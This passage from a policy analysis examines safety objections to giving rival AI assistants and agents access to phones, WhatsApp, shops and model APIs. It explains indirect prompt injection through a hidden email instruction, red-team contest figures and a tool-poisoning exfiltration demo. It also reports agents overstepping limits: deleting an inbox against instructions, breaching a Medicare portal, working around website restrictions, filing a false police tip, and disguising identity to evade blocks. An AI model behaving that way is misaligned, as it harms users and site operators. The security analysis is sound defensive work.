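Some outsiders already have deep access through the vetted partnerships that Kleidermacher and Liderman describe. Apple announced a partnership with Google over Gemini in January 2026, as Bruegel notes. These partnerships don't show that a scheme open to everyone would be equally safe, because a phone maker can choose a few partners, negotiate a contract with each, and drop one that misbehaves. And a partner that supplies a model doesn't necessarily get access to everything on the phone.

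Desktop computers offer a closer comparison. The owner of a Mac can allow an outside program to record the screen and control other apps. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted the whole email inbox of a director at Meta, even though she had told it to wait for confirmation, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. Apple cites the case as a warning about agents. The case also suggests that Apple accepts a risk on its computers that it calls unacceptable on its phones. Apple could defend the difference by arguing, for instance, that phones hold more sensitive data or that their owners are easier to deceive, but it would need evidence.

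Apple worries that nobody would know who was responsible if an independent body had approved a harmful app. For AI assistants, keeping clear records of what each one did and showing its name on the screen would mostly solve this problem, so fear of unfair blame is not a reason to refuse access.

### What Google's fraud figures can show

Kleidermacher and Liderman support their objections with many statistics about fraud. They cite Pew Research Center's finding that 68% of people receive a scam call every week and 61% a scam text. They also say that the FBI recorded over 22,000 complaints related to AI in one year, with losses of nearly $893 million. The post's two figures for worldwide scam losses are inconsistent. It puts the losses at roughly 1% of global GDP, but the $442 billion it gives for one year would be less than half of that.

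More importantly, the figures predate rivals' new access, and none compares people who use rival assistants with people who don't. So they generally give no reason to refuse or restrict access.

One of the figures has some bearing on the opt-out from certification. In a 2025 report by the security company Malwarebytes, 36% of the people surveyed had fallen for a mobile scam. If so many people can be deceived, some will turn off a protection when a convincing caller tells them to. To estimate how many, Google would need to know how often victims installed an app or changed a security setting on a scammer's instructions. It could check its own records of Android fraud, and compare phones whose owners had allowed apps from outside its store with phones whose owners had not.

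## Testing the objection that AI assistants can be hijacked

An independent laboratory can find out where an assistant sends its owner's data, and an assessor can ask who has access to recordings. Neither check reveals much about what the assistant will do if a stranger manages to give it orders. A single email may lead even a certified assistant from a trustworthy provider to harm its owner. Watches and headphones don't have this weakness, so it is the best reason to treat AI assistants differently from earlier products, although Gemini and Siri have it too.

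### How an email can redirect an assistant

Suppose Marta asks her assistant whether any of today's emails are urgent. The assistant calls a function in her email app, which returns the text of her new messages. One warns that a contract deadline is about to pass. Another looks like an advert but includes an instruction, written for assistants, to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the assistant does both, and Marta reads a summary of her other emails and misses the deadline.

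Dziemian, Lin and colleagues used a scenario much like this in a public contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The attacker needs only Marta's email address. The assistant uses powers she gave it, and its answer gives her no reason to suspect anything. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but the logs are usually too long and complicated for people to check.

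The weakness arises because a language model receives the provider's standing instructions, Marta's question and the text of her emails as what Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (short pieces of text). Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some of them priority. But the model processes the labels as more text, and training makes it likely but not certain to respect them.

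Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands and data separately. That is harder with an assistant, because people often want it to act on what it reads. If Jonas emails Marta asking her to bring wine on Friday, she may want the assistant to add wine to the shopping list. Jonas's request and the advert are both sentences in an email, but the assistant has to act on the request and ignore the advert.

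Criminals are already trying to hijack AI agents. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) described criminals developing tools for this kind of attack. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reported that another security company, Check Point, recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Those figures count attempts rather than successful attacks, and some of the rise may come from better detection.

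Attacks also work on well-known products. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days in July.

### What 272,000 attempts showed

Dziemian and colleagues' contest is the best public evidence on how often such attacks succeed. The security company Gray Swan ran it with help from AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The models used tools such as email, wrote software, or operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

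Each scenario specified the user's request, the place where the attacker could write, and the harmful action. The contestant wrote the hostile text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the action and its final answer gave no sign of it. A program checked whether the model had carried out the action, and an AI model judged whether the answer revealed it. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't target one developer.

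The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and at least some worked on every model. They succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). In the main rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. The success rate against Gemini rose to 16.2% when it operated a screen, a task close to what screen automation would let an assistant do on Android.

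More capable models were not reliably safer. Models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with their resistance to attack, and with so few models the correlation could easily have been chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. These results are another reason to doubt that Google's condition about "advanced reasoning capabilities" protects anyone from attack.

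The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. With only small changes, one attack template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

The contest didn't measure how often assistants get hijacked in ordinary use. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker usually has to guess. The organisers asked developers to turn off their filters, and most models ran without the extended reasoning they can do before answering. Contestants also put more effort into some models and scenarios than others. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single-step attack.

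Even that may be too reassuring, because the contestants were human. OpenAI has since built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it on GPT-5.1 in a copy of the contest. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate because nobody has yet found the attacks that work on it.

### Why newer results are hard to compare

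Developers have made progress since the contest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks from OpenAI and Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's detailed results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), which collects results from different sources, lists scores from May on a separate test, LivePI.

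| Test | Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Successful attacks | 3.77% |
| OpenAI's own attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Successful attacks | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan's attacks | GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Anthropic's test on a screen, without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | Success on a single attempt | 17.8% |
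| Anthropic's test on a screen, without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Anthropic's test on a screen, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| LivePI | Claude Opus 4.6 | Successful attacks | 10.7% |
| LivePI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Successful attacks | 27.2% |
| LivePI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Successful attacks | 29.6% |

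A provider could truthfully quote almost any of these figures. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at rates from 10.7% to 78.6%, while in a tightly limited coding environment all 200 attempts failed. A certificate that requires "a success rate below 5%" would therefore mean very little unless it named the test, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. Even then, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out, the percentages do not give the probability of a real breach.

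OpenAI's results also show why the attacks should come from someone other than the developer. Astra's failure rate was about 18 times lower than Sol's on OpenAI's own test, but about three times lower on Gray Swan's. Some of that gap is expected because the two measures differ. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, and a model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained with. Even Gray Swan's attacks may not be entirely new to developers, since Gray Swan shares contest data with them.

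Newer versions do not always resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking these attacks. Simula criticized Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

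### How small risks add up

A low success rate can still produce a substantial risk if an assistant meets many attacks. Call the chance that one attack succeeds *p*. The assistant then resists one attack with probability 1 − *p*, and resists *n* attacks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose that, among all the emails and websites Marta's assistant reads, there are 50 texts written to hijack it. If each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22%. At 2% each, it is 64%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of what a typical owner will face.

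The formula also assumes that attacks are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Real attacks are related. If Marta gets the same malicious advert 50 times and her assistant resists it the first time, it will probably resist most of the others. In Anthropic's test, the success rate was 17.8% per attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts, but it took 200. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on them achieved little.

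The expected number of successes is *n* × *p*, whether or not the attacks are independent. With 50 attacks, it is 0.25 at the lower rate and 1 at the higher one. This may be the more useful figure for a regulator looking at millions of phones. Independence still matters at that scale, because one attack that works on a popular assistant could work on many phones on the same day.

### What defences can and cannot do

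Training makes a model less likely to obey hostile text but, as the test results show, doesn't make it immune. Providers also use filters that look for suspicious text before the model reads it or suspicious actions before the assistant carries them out. In Anthropic's screen-based test, the safeguards cut the attack success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a useful reduction but not enough to rely on alone.

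Another common defence is to ask the owner to approve an action. For example, OpenAI tells Astra to get the user's approval before it makes purchases or sends certain messages. Such approvals would stop many harmful actions but probably not the attack on Marta's emails, because few people would want to confirm every time an assistant marks a message as read.

People can also approve the wrong thing. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration in which Invariant Labs, a group of security researchers, built a tool that seemed to offer a random fact of the day. The tool later changed its description so that the assistant misused a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved. The assistant appeared to send an ordinary message but sent the user's whole message history to the attacker. Approval requests would work better if the phone's operating system wrote them, using the real recipient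 and contents, than if the assistant described its own action.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from determining what it does next. For example, the assistant could plan its steps before opening any emails. Because Marta asked for a summary, the plan would allow it to read messages but not change them, so the instruction to mark one as read would fail even if the model tried to follow it. The model might still leave the deadline out of the summary. The design also helps little when Marta asks the assistant to do whatever Jonas's email says, because the email then has to determine the action.

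No defence is complete, so it makes sense to limit the damage a successful attack can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) takes this approach. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the guidance jointly in May. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). The British agency's summary, which New Business republished, recommends starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks. Organisations should also consider whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

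The guidance is for organisations, not individual users, but it is awkward for every company in this dispute. An assistant that can search all of Marta's messages and operate her other apps has the kind of broad access the agencies warn against, whether Google or a rival provides it.

### Comparing the rival with Gemini

If Marta switches from Gemini to a rival, she replaces the risk of Gemini being hijacked with the risk of the rival being hijacked. The mandate adds the difference between these two risks. In the earlier illustration, if the rate is 0.5% for Gemini and 2% for the rival, switching raises her chance of at least one successful attack by about 40 percentage points. Switching lowers it by the same amount if the rates are reversed, and makes no difference if they are equal, however high they are.

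The public results don't suggest that Gemini would win this comparison. In both Dziemian and colleagues' contest and the LivePI results, attackers succeeded most often against Google's model and least often against Anthropic's. Google has released newer models since then, and a model in a test lacks some of the protections of a finished phone assistant, so the results don't prove that Gemini is less safe than its rivals today. But they rule out assuming that it is safer, and Google is in the best position to supply better evidence. The same applies to Apple if it makes this argument for Siri.

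Some people may start using an assistant only because a rival becomes available, rather than switching from another one. For them, all of the rival's risk is new, which gives a gatekeeper a slightly better argument. But Google also encourages people who have never used an assistant to try Gemini, so it evidently accepts a similar risk for its own customers.

Other people will use two assistants. If both read the same 50 hostile texts, one with a hijack rate of 0.5% and the other with 2%, the chance that at least one gets hijacked is about 72%, again assuming independence. That is only a little higher than the chance for the weaker assistant alone. Since many attacks work on several models, the real increase would probably be even smaller. The phone could also reduce this increase by letting only the assistant Marta asked for help read her emails.

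### What could still favour the gatekeeper

Google may have other advantages that a success rate doesn't measure, such as telemetry, the data that phones send back about how they are working. Telemetry may let Google notice an attack before a small provider does. However, a large AI developer can see attacks on its own assistant across phones, computers and websites, including some that Google can't see. Telemetry would support restricting a particular rival only if that rival couldn't adequately detect attacks.

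Google may also fix problems faster because it controls both Gemini and Android, especially when the fix involves the operating system, such as blocking an action in the phone's settings. But such a fix can protect every company's assistant. When the problem is in the model, a rival can often update it on its own servers without waiting for Google. A regulator can settle whether Google is faster by asking each company when it learned of serious flaws and when it fixed them.

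A single assistant on Android would also be simpler to defend, because Google's engineers would have only one product to test and attackers would have one fewer way in for each rival kept out. But an attack that beat that assistant would work on everyone. Variety offers some protection, though less than one might hope. In the contest, attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. So adding a weak assistant mainly endangers the people who use it, and a strong attack is likely to threaten most assistants anyway.

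A gatekeeper doesn't automatically have any of these advantages, and a regulator can check all of them. If Google shows that it detects attacks in hours and a particular rival takes weeks, that would justify requiring the rival to improve before it gets the most powerful features, but not refusing those features to another rival that responds as quickly as Google.

### A standard for every assistant

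The hijacking objection supports a security standard that every assistant must meet, including the gatekeeper's own. Google can already require assistants to be "adequately hardened" before they get the five restricted features. A certifier could turn that requirement into a fair test by running Gemini and its rivals through the same scenarios with the same permissions, using recent attacks that none of the developers had seen. The certifier should test finished assistants with their filters on, because those are what people will use, and repeat the test when a provider changes the underlying model.

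The test has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. If an assistant fails 5 times in 1,000 independent attempts, its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Distinguishing a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate with reasonable confidence would take roughly 5,000 attempts on each assistant. People could hardly write that many good attacks within the four weeks allowed for an application, but an automated attacker could. Google should not be able to reject a rival over a difference that might be due to chance.

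The pass mark could be Gemini's own result, so that switching to a certified rival would never add a significant risk. But if Gemini did badly, rivals could do just as badly and still be certified. A fixed limit would protect people better, but Google would have to keep Gemini within it. If no assistant could meet a reasonable limit for screen automation, the right response would be to restrict the feature for all of them until one could. Article 6(7) would allow this, because Gemini would lose the feature too.

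A demanding standard needn't keep small companies out. Resistance to attack depends heavily on the model, and a small provider can build its assistant on another company's robust model. The provider would then depend on that company for both its product and its certificate. This is a commercial risk, but not a reason for Google to refuse the provider.

The standard would leave one gap, because apps can get live screen contents without a certificate. If an untested assistant can also open websites or send data to a server, a hijacker might be able to steal those contents without using the restricted features. Google has a good case for extending the hardening requirement to live screen contents, provided it applies the same requirement to Gemini.

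## Testing objections to outside agents in apps and websites

A rival assistant that passes every check on Marta's phone still has to order her lasagne sheets from a supermarket. The supermarket did not choose the assistant, has no contract with its provider, and may not know that an assistant is placing the order. Two large companies with AI products of their own have tried to keep such outsiders off their services. Meta banned rival chatbots from WhatsApp, and Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped in its store.

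### Two ways into a service

The first way for an agent to get access is through an interface that the service provides for outside software. The agent's provider registers with the supermarket and receives a key that identifies it. Marta then approves the link on the supermarket's own page, so the agent's provider never sees her password. The supermarket issues a token, a digital pass that lets this agent act on her account.

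The other way is for the agent to use Marta's own login. It opens the supermarket's website in a browser where she is already logged in, or logs in with a password she has supplied, then reads the page and clicks. The early agents worked like this, but Bostoen and Krämer expected it to be only a first step before interfaces were designed for agents.

| | Interface that the service provides | Customer's login and screen |
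|---|---|---|
| Identification | The agent's provider presents its own key | The service sees the customer, unless the agent announces itself |
| Limits | The service can allow orders but block, say, a change of address | The agent can do almost anything the customer can |
| Records | The log separates the agent's actions from the customer's | The agent's clicks look like the customer's |
| Revocation | The customer or the service cancels one agent's token | The customer ends the session or changes the password; the service must first detect the agent |

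Suppose the assistant orders 40 boxes of pasta when Marta wanted four. If it ordered through an interface, the supermarket can see which agent placed the order and check whether the same agent has made similar mistakes for other customers. The supermarket can't do this if the assistant used a shared login, because the order looks as if Marta placed it herself.

Access through an interface can still be risky. A token that allows everything is nearly as dangerous as a password, and a provider that stores tokens for a million customers is an attractive target for thieves. Access through the customer's login can be made safer if the password stays on the customer's device and the agent identifies itself, but the service has to rely on the agent's provider to ensure both.

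### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. AI companies used it to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. The Spanish company Elcano launched its chatbot Luzia there in 2023, and ChatGPT became available in December 2024. Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in March 2025.

On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar AI providers from the interface if AI was the main thing they offered, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion" (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). Chatbots already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to leave. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders, and Meta AI remained available on WhatsApp.

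Meta's technical objection to the chatbots was about load. A spokesperson said chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to GDN Online. Meta told the Italian authority that interruptions were already occurring at low levels of use, and that it had to protect the integrity of the interface and WhatsApp's performance. Hidden identity and shared passwords were not the problem, since the chatbot companies had registered with Meta and accepted its terms. Their chatbots received the messages people sent them but had no general access to other chats.

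Meta also argued in the same defence that general-purpose chatbots undermined the business model that had justified its investment in the interface, which it had built for businesses to talk to their customers. That may be a fair commercial complaint about who pays, but it doesn't describe a danger to anyone.

The chatbot companies disputed the claim about load. OpenAI said it had only a few million weekly users on WhatsApp, compared with WhatsApp's total of more than two billion. Its messages were ordinary text, and its own servers generated the replies. OpenAI also said it had offered Meta staff and money to handle the traffic, and that Meta had replied that the issue was strategic priorities. Elcano had asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message.

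Meta pointed out that the ban affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 business accounts in the EU. The ban was therefore narrow, but the number of accounts is a poor measure of load, since one popular chatbot can send more messages than thousands of restaurants. Traffic figures for each account, with the dates and causes of the interruptions, would have been much more useful. The public version of the Italian decision leaves out the details that Meta gave, so outsiders cannot check them.

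Even if the load was real, the ban was a poor way to control it. It depended on what a company sold rather than how many messages it sent, so it excluded even little-used assistants while allowing busy customer-service bots. A limit on messages per minute would have controlled the load directly. Meta had also charged for chatbot conversations until November 2024, when it chose to make them free. By then, Elcano's monthly payments had grown from about $5,000 to more than $1 million in little over a year.

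### How the authorities answered Meta

In December 2025, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. It found that Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position, because the ban removed only Meta AI's competitors and abruptly ended existing contracts without justification. It also rejected the idea that chatbots had never belonged on WhatsApp. Meta had promoted them to developers since 2022 and set prices for their messages, so they had evidently suited its business model.

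The European Commission opened its own case in the same month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp on 4 March 2026, but for a fee. Their return makes it harder to argue that WhatsApp's systems could not support them. In April the Commission extended its case to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

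On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 2025. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that Meta's fee had, at first sight, the same practical effect as its earlier ban. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that in the full decision, published in October, the Commission also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified excluding rivals.

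Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). Meta has a point about OpenAI, which had offered to contribute and now pays nothing for these messages. A charge based on the real cost of carrying them would be easier to defend than the ban or the fee that the Commission rejected.

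Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The main investigation is still open and has no deadline. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Both authorities' decisions give good reason to be sceptical of a vague claim about load, but they were based on a first look at the evidence and don't finally settle whether Meta broke the law.

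They also applied competition law rather than the DMA, whose messaging duty helps only other messaging services. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* says the Commission could arguably have relied on the DMA's rules against favouring one's own services. Competition law has no integrity clause, but a dominant company can try to show an objective justification for refusing access. We therefore can't infer from Meta's use of "integrity" how the Commission would read that word in Article 6(7) of the DMA.

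### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent that can shop for its user. The agent has no interface to Amazon's store, so it works through the user's logged-in account. Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025 under federal and state laws against unauthorised computer access.

Amazon's most specific security claim was that Perplexity's Comet agent hid its identity. In its complaint, Amazon said the agent presented itself as an ordinary Google Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity released an update within a day that got around the block. Amazon also said the agent put customers' accounts and data at risk, and argued more generally that outside shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to deal with them.

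Perplexity (2025) replied in a post, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and that Comet stored login details only on the customer's device. It argued that Amazon's real aim was to protect its advertising income, since an agent doesn't look at sponsored products the way a person does.

Both sides may be right. An independent laboratory could check where Comet keeps passwords and how it identifies itself, so these claims meet the standard for a testable objection. But if an agent hides its identity, that justifies requiring it to identify itself, and that alone is not a reason to exclude it once it does. Amazon should also have to show that its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other companies' websites, avoids the same dangers.

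In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction barring Comet from customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that the agent had its users' permission but lacked Amazon's. The appeals court that covers California had drawn this distinction in 2016, in Facebook's case against Power Ventures. Facebook's users had let Power Ventures into their accounts, but the court held that it also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had told it to stop.

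Amazon had to show a loss of at least $5,000 to bring its federal claim, and it relied on the hours its employees had spent building tools to keep Comet out. The judge therefore did not need to find that the agent had defrauded anyone or leaked any customer's data. The appeals court paused the injunction later in March while it considered Perplexity's challenge. The injunction was a preliminary ruling on who may authorise access, and did not decide whether refusing access is necessary for security.

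A European regulator should therefore be careful with the case, because under the American law Amazon could refuse permission without proving that the agent was dangerous. A company with a duty to give access would have to prove much more to refuse it.

### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had caused trouble on other people's websites. No criminal had hijacked the agents, so tests of resistance to hijacking might not have caught the problem.

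By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

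*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, while Anthropic was testing it or using it internally. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

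In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

These cases show that a website may have to wait two or three months for an agent's developer to tell it what happened. If the agent that sent the tip had identified itself, the police could at least have seen where the tip came from and asked Anthropic about it. Many of the cases came from tests and internal work, so they don't show how often a finished shopping agent will make a mistake.

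The cases also show why a website should enforce its own limits. A notice against changing a customer's address will not stop an agent that tries to get around it. The website can prevent the change by leaving that function out of the interface agents use, unless the agent can find another way to change the address.

### Whether a shop will get the blame

Retailers reasonably worry about being blamed for other companies' mistakes. If Marta receives 40 boxes of pasta, she will probably complain to the supermarket first, even if her assistant misread the request. If the supermarket blames the assistant's provider, the provider may say that the supermarket's website displayed the quantity confusingly.

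Telling customers who is responsible doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody still has to pay for returns. But refusing every agent would be excessive if the supermarket can find out who made the mistake and recover the cost.

Good records would settle many of these disputes. The supermarket needs a record of which agent placed the order and what the supermarket's website showed at the time. The agent's provider needs a record of what Marta asked for. If she wrote "four boxes" and the agent ordered 40, the provider should normally pay. If she wrote "40" by mistake, she should be treated like a customer who typed the wrong number on the website.

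A supermarket can also prevent some of these mistakes by asking Marta to confirm an unusually large order in its own app, where the agent can't answer for her. It should apply the same check to people who order by hand, since they also mistype quantities. The objection about blame therefore supports identification, records and a rule about who pays, and it could support refusing a provider that won't accept responsibility for its own errors.

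### Whether a shop can trust an unknown agent

The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic make it harder to judge an agent's trustworthiness by how well known its developer is. Both companies have large safety teams, yet their agents did things on government websites that nobody had asked for. A small company's agent might be worse, but a website would need evidence about that agent to know.

Useful evidence would include whether the agent identifies itself, whether it stops when a website refuses an action, and how quickly its provider reports incidents. An assessor could test the first two on a copy of a shop's website. If the test showed that the agent disguises itself as Chrome, the shop might have good grounds to refuse the agent, but the shop would have to reconsider once the provider fixed the problem.

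But requiring agents to identify themselves makes them easier to block, and a shop may want to block them for commercial reasons. Amazon could use the identification to keep out Perplexity's agent while letting in those of its preferred partners. A provider that expects this has a reason to disguise its agent, which gives the shop a better security argument for blocking it. A duty to identify agents works much better when it comes with a rule about when a shop may refuse one.

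### How the EU opened bank accounts

The EU has dealt with a similar problem in banking. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, log in as the customers and copy their balances from the page, a practice known as screen scraping. Banks warned that this was dangerous. But many customers wanted the apps, and for a long time their banks offered no better way to connect them to their accounts.

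The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, made banks give two kinds of outside company access to a customer's account if the customer agrees. One kind reads account information, and the other starts payments. A company that starts payments needs a licence from a national regulator, while one that only reads accounts needs a lighter registration. Both need insurance or a similar guarantee to cover harm they cause.

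Technical rules that took effect in September 2019 added a requirement that the outside company identify itself with a qualified certificate, an electronic identity document from a supervised issuer. The certificate shows the company's name and what its regulator allows it to do. A bank can check the certificate automatically, without having to form its own opinion of the company.

The rules also limit what the outside company may do. A payment company can't change the amount or the recipient, and a company that reads accounts may look only at those the customer has chosen. It can normally check them no more than four times a day unless the customer is actively asking for information. That limit doesn't suit a messaging service, though it would otherwise have addressed much of Meta's concern about load.

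A bank can refuse one of these companies only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. The outside company must reveal who it is, but the bank can't use that information just to keep out a competitor. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity lacks this combination of required identification and limits on refusal.

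The directive also covers liability. If a payment company starts a payment that the customer did not authorise, the bank normally has to refund the customer by the end of the next business day, so the customer does not have to work out which company made the mistake. If the payment company was responsible, it must compensate the bank, and it has to prove that its own part of the transaction worked properly.

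Banks did not always provide good interfaces. In 2020 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national bank regulators, had to explain which practices counted as illegal obstacles, such as making customers prove their identity more often than necessary. Under the technical rules, if a bank's special interface stops working, an outside company can generally use the customer's ordinary login page instead, as long as it still identifies itself. Regulators can exempt banks from this rule if their interfaces are reliable enough. This gives banks a reason to make their interfaces work, because otherwise outside companies can use the login page, which the banks were trying to avoid.

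### Why a refusal can make things less safe

Much the same can happen with AI agents. When Meta closed the WhatsApp interface, people who wanted help with a message could no longer send it to a rival's chatbot. If they instead let an assistant operate WhatsApp on their phone's screen, it could see whole conversations. Closing the interface would then have replaced a registered outsider that had limited access with one that Meta can barely distinguish from the user.

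Not everyone would go to this trouble. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024, monthly users fell by 50–60%. OpenAI told the Italian authority that only a small proportion of its weekly WhatsApp users had switched to its app when encouraged to. Many people may stop using a rival assistant when it becomes inconvenient. A company that refuses an interface therefore reduces one risk by reducing competition, but it also moves its most determined customers to a riskier route. Before accepting the refusal, a regulator should ask how many customers are likely to give up the rival assistant and how many are likely to take the riskier route.

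The bank rules would need some changes to suit shopping agents. A payment company carries out an instruction with a fixed amount and recipient, but an agent may have to choose the shop, the product and the quantity. A licence can show who is responsible for the agent, but not whether it will choose well. Online shops also vary much more than bank accounts, and a small shop might struggle to build an interface for the few customers who use agents.

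A small shop could instead let agents use the ordinary login if they identify themselves, and ask the customer to confirm anything expensive. An agent that buys groceries may not need a full financial licence, but one that can move money between accounts clearly does. A large service that already runs an interface for other businesses has a weaker excuse for refusing agents. Meta had registration, contracts and the means to suspend individual chatbots, so it could have excluded any that caused trouble and kept the rest.

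## Testing objections to mandated access to model APIs

A company that sells access to an AI model through an API has even more control over outsiders than Meta had over the chatbots on WhatsApp, because it also runs the model and can refuse individual requests. A law requiring it to serve competitors might preserve this control or remove most of it, depending on how much of the model they received. The DMA does not impose this duty for models on a provider's own servers, but the Android decision does for compact models on the phone.

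### Where each safety layer runs

Suppose a travel company builds a trip planner on a developer's model, and someone asks it to write a text message that looks like it came from a bank. The model's developer has several chances to prevent this.

The developer can train the model to refuse such requests before serving any customers. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, so the tendency to refuse remains wherever the model runs.

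When a request arrives, one filtering program can check it before the model processes it, and another can check the answer before the travel company receives it. With an ordinary API, both can run on the developer's servers, where the customer cannot tamper with them.

Customer checks usually come before the first request, when the developer can ask who the travel company is, what it is building and who will use it. Later monitoring can reveal patterns that a filter misses. A single fake bank message might be for a course on fraud prevention, but 5,000 versions in one night would be hard to explain that way. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google stores prompts and responses from paying customers for a limited time to detect violations of its rules and make legally required disclosures.

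A developer's usage rules can't stop a request by themselves. They list what customers may not do, and give the developer grounds to close the account of a customer that breaks them.

### What remains as access gets deeper

A mandate could require only ordinary access, in which a competitor sends requests and gets answers. It could also require fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts a copy of the model using examples the competitor supplies. Or it could cover a model installed on people's own devices.

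| Safety layer | Ordinary requests | Customer fine-tuning | Model installed on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Unchanged | Possibly weaker | Unchanged, unless someone alters the model |
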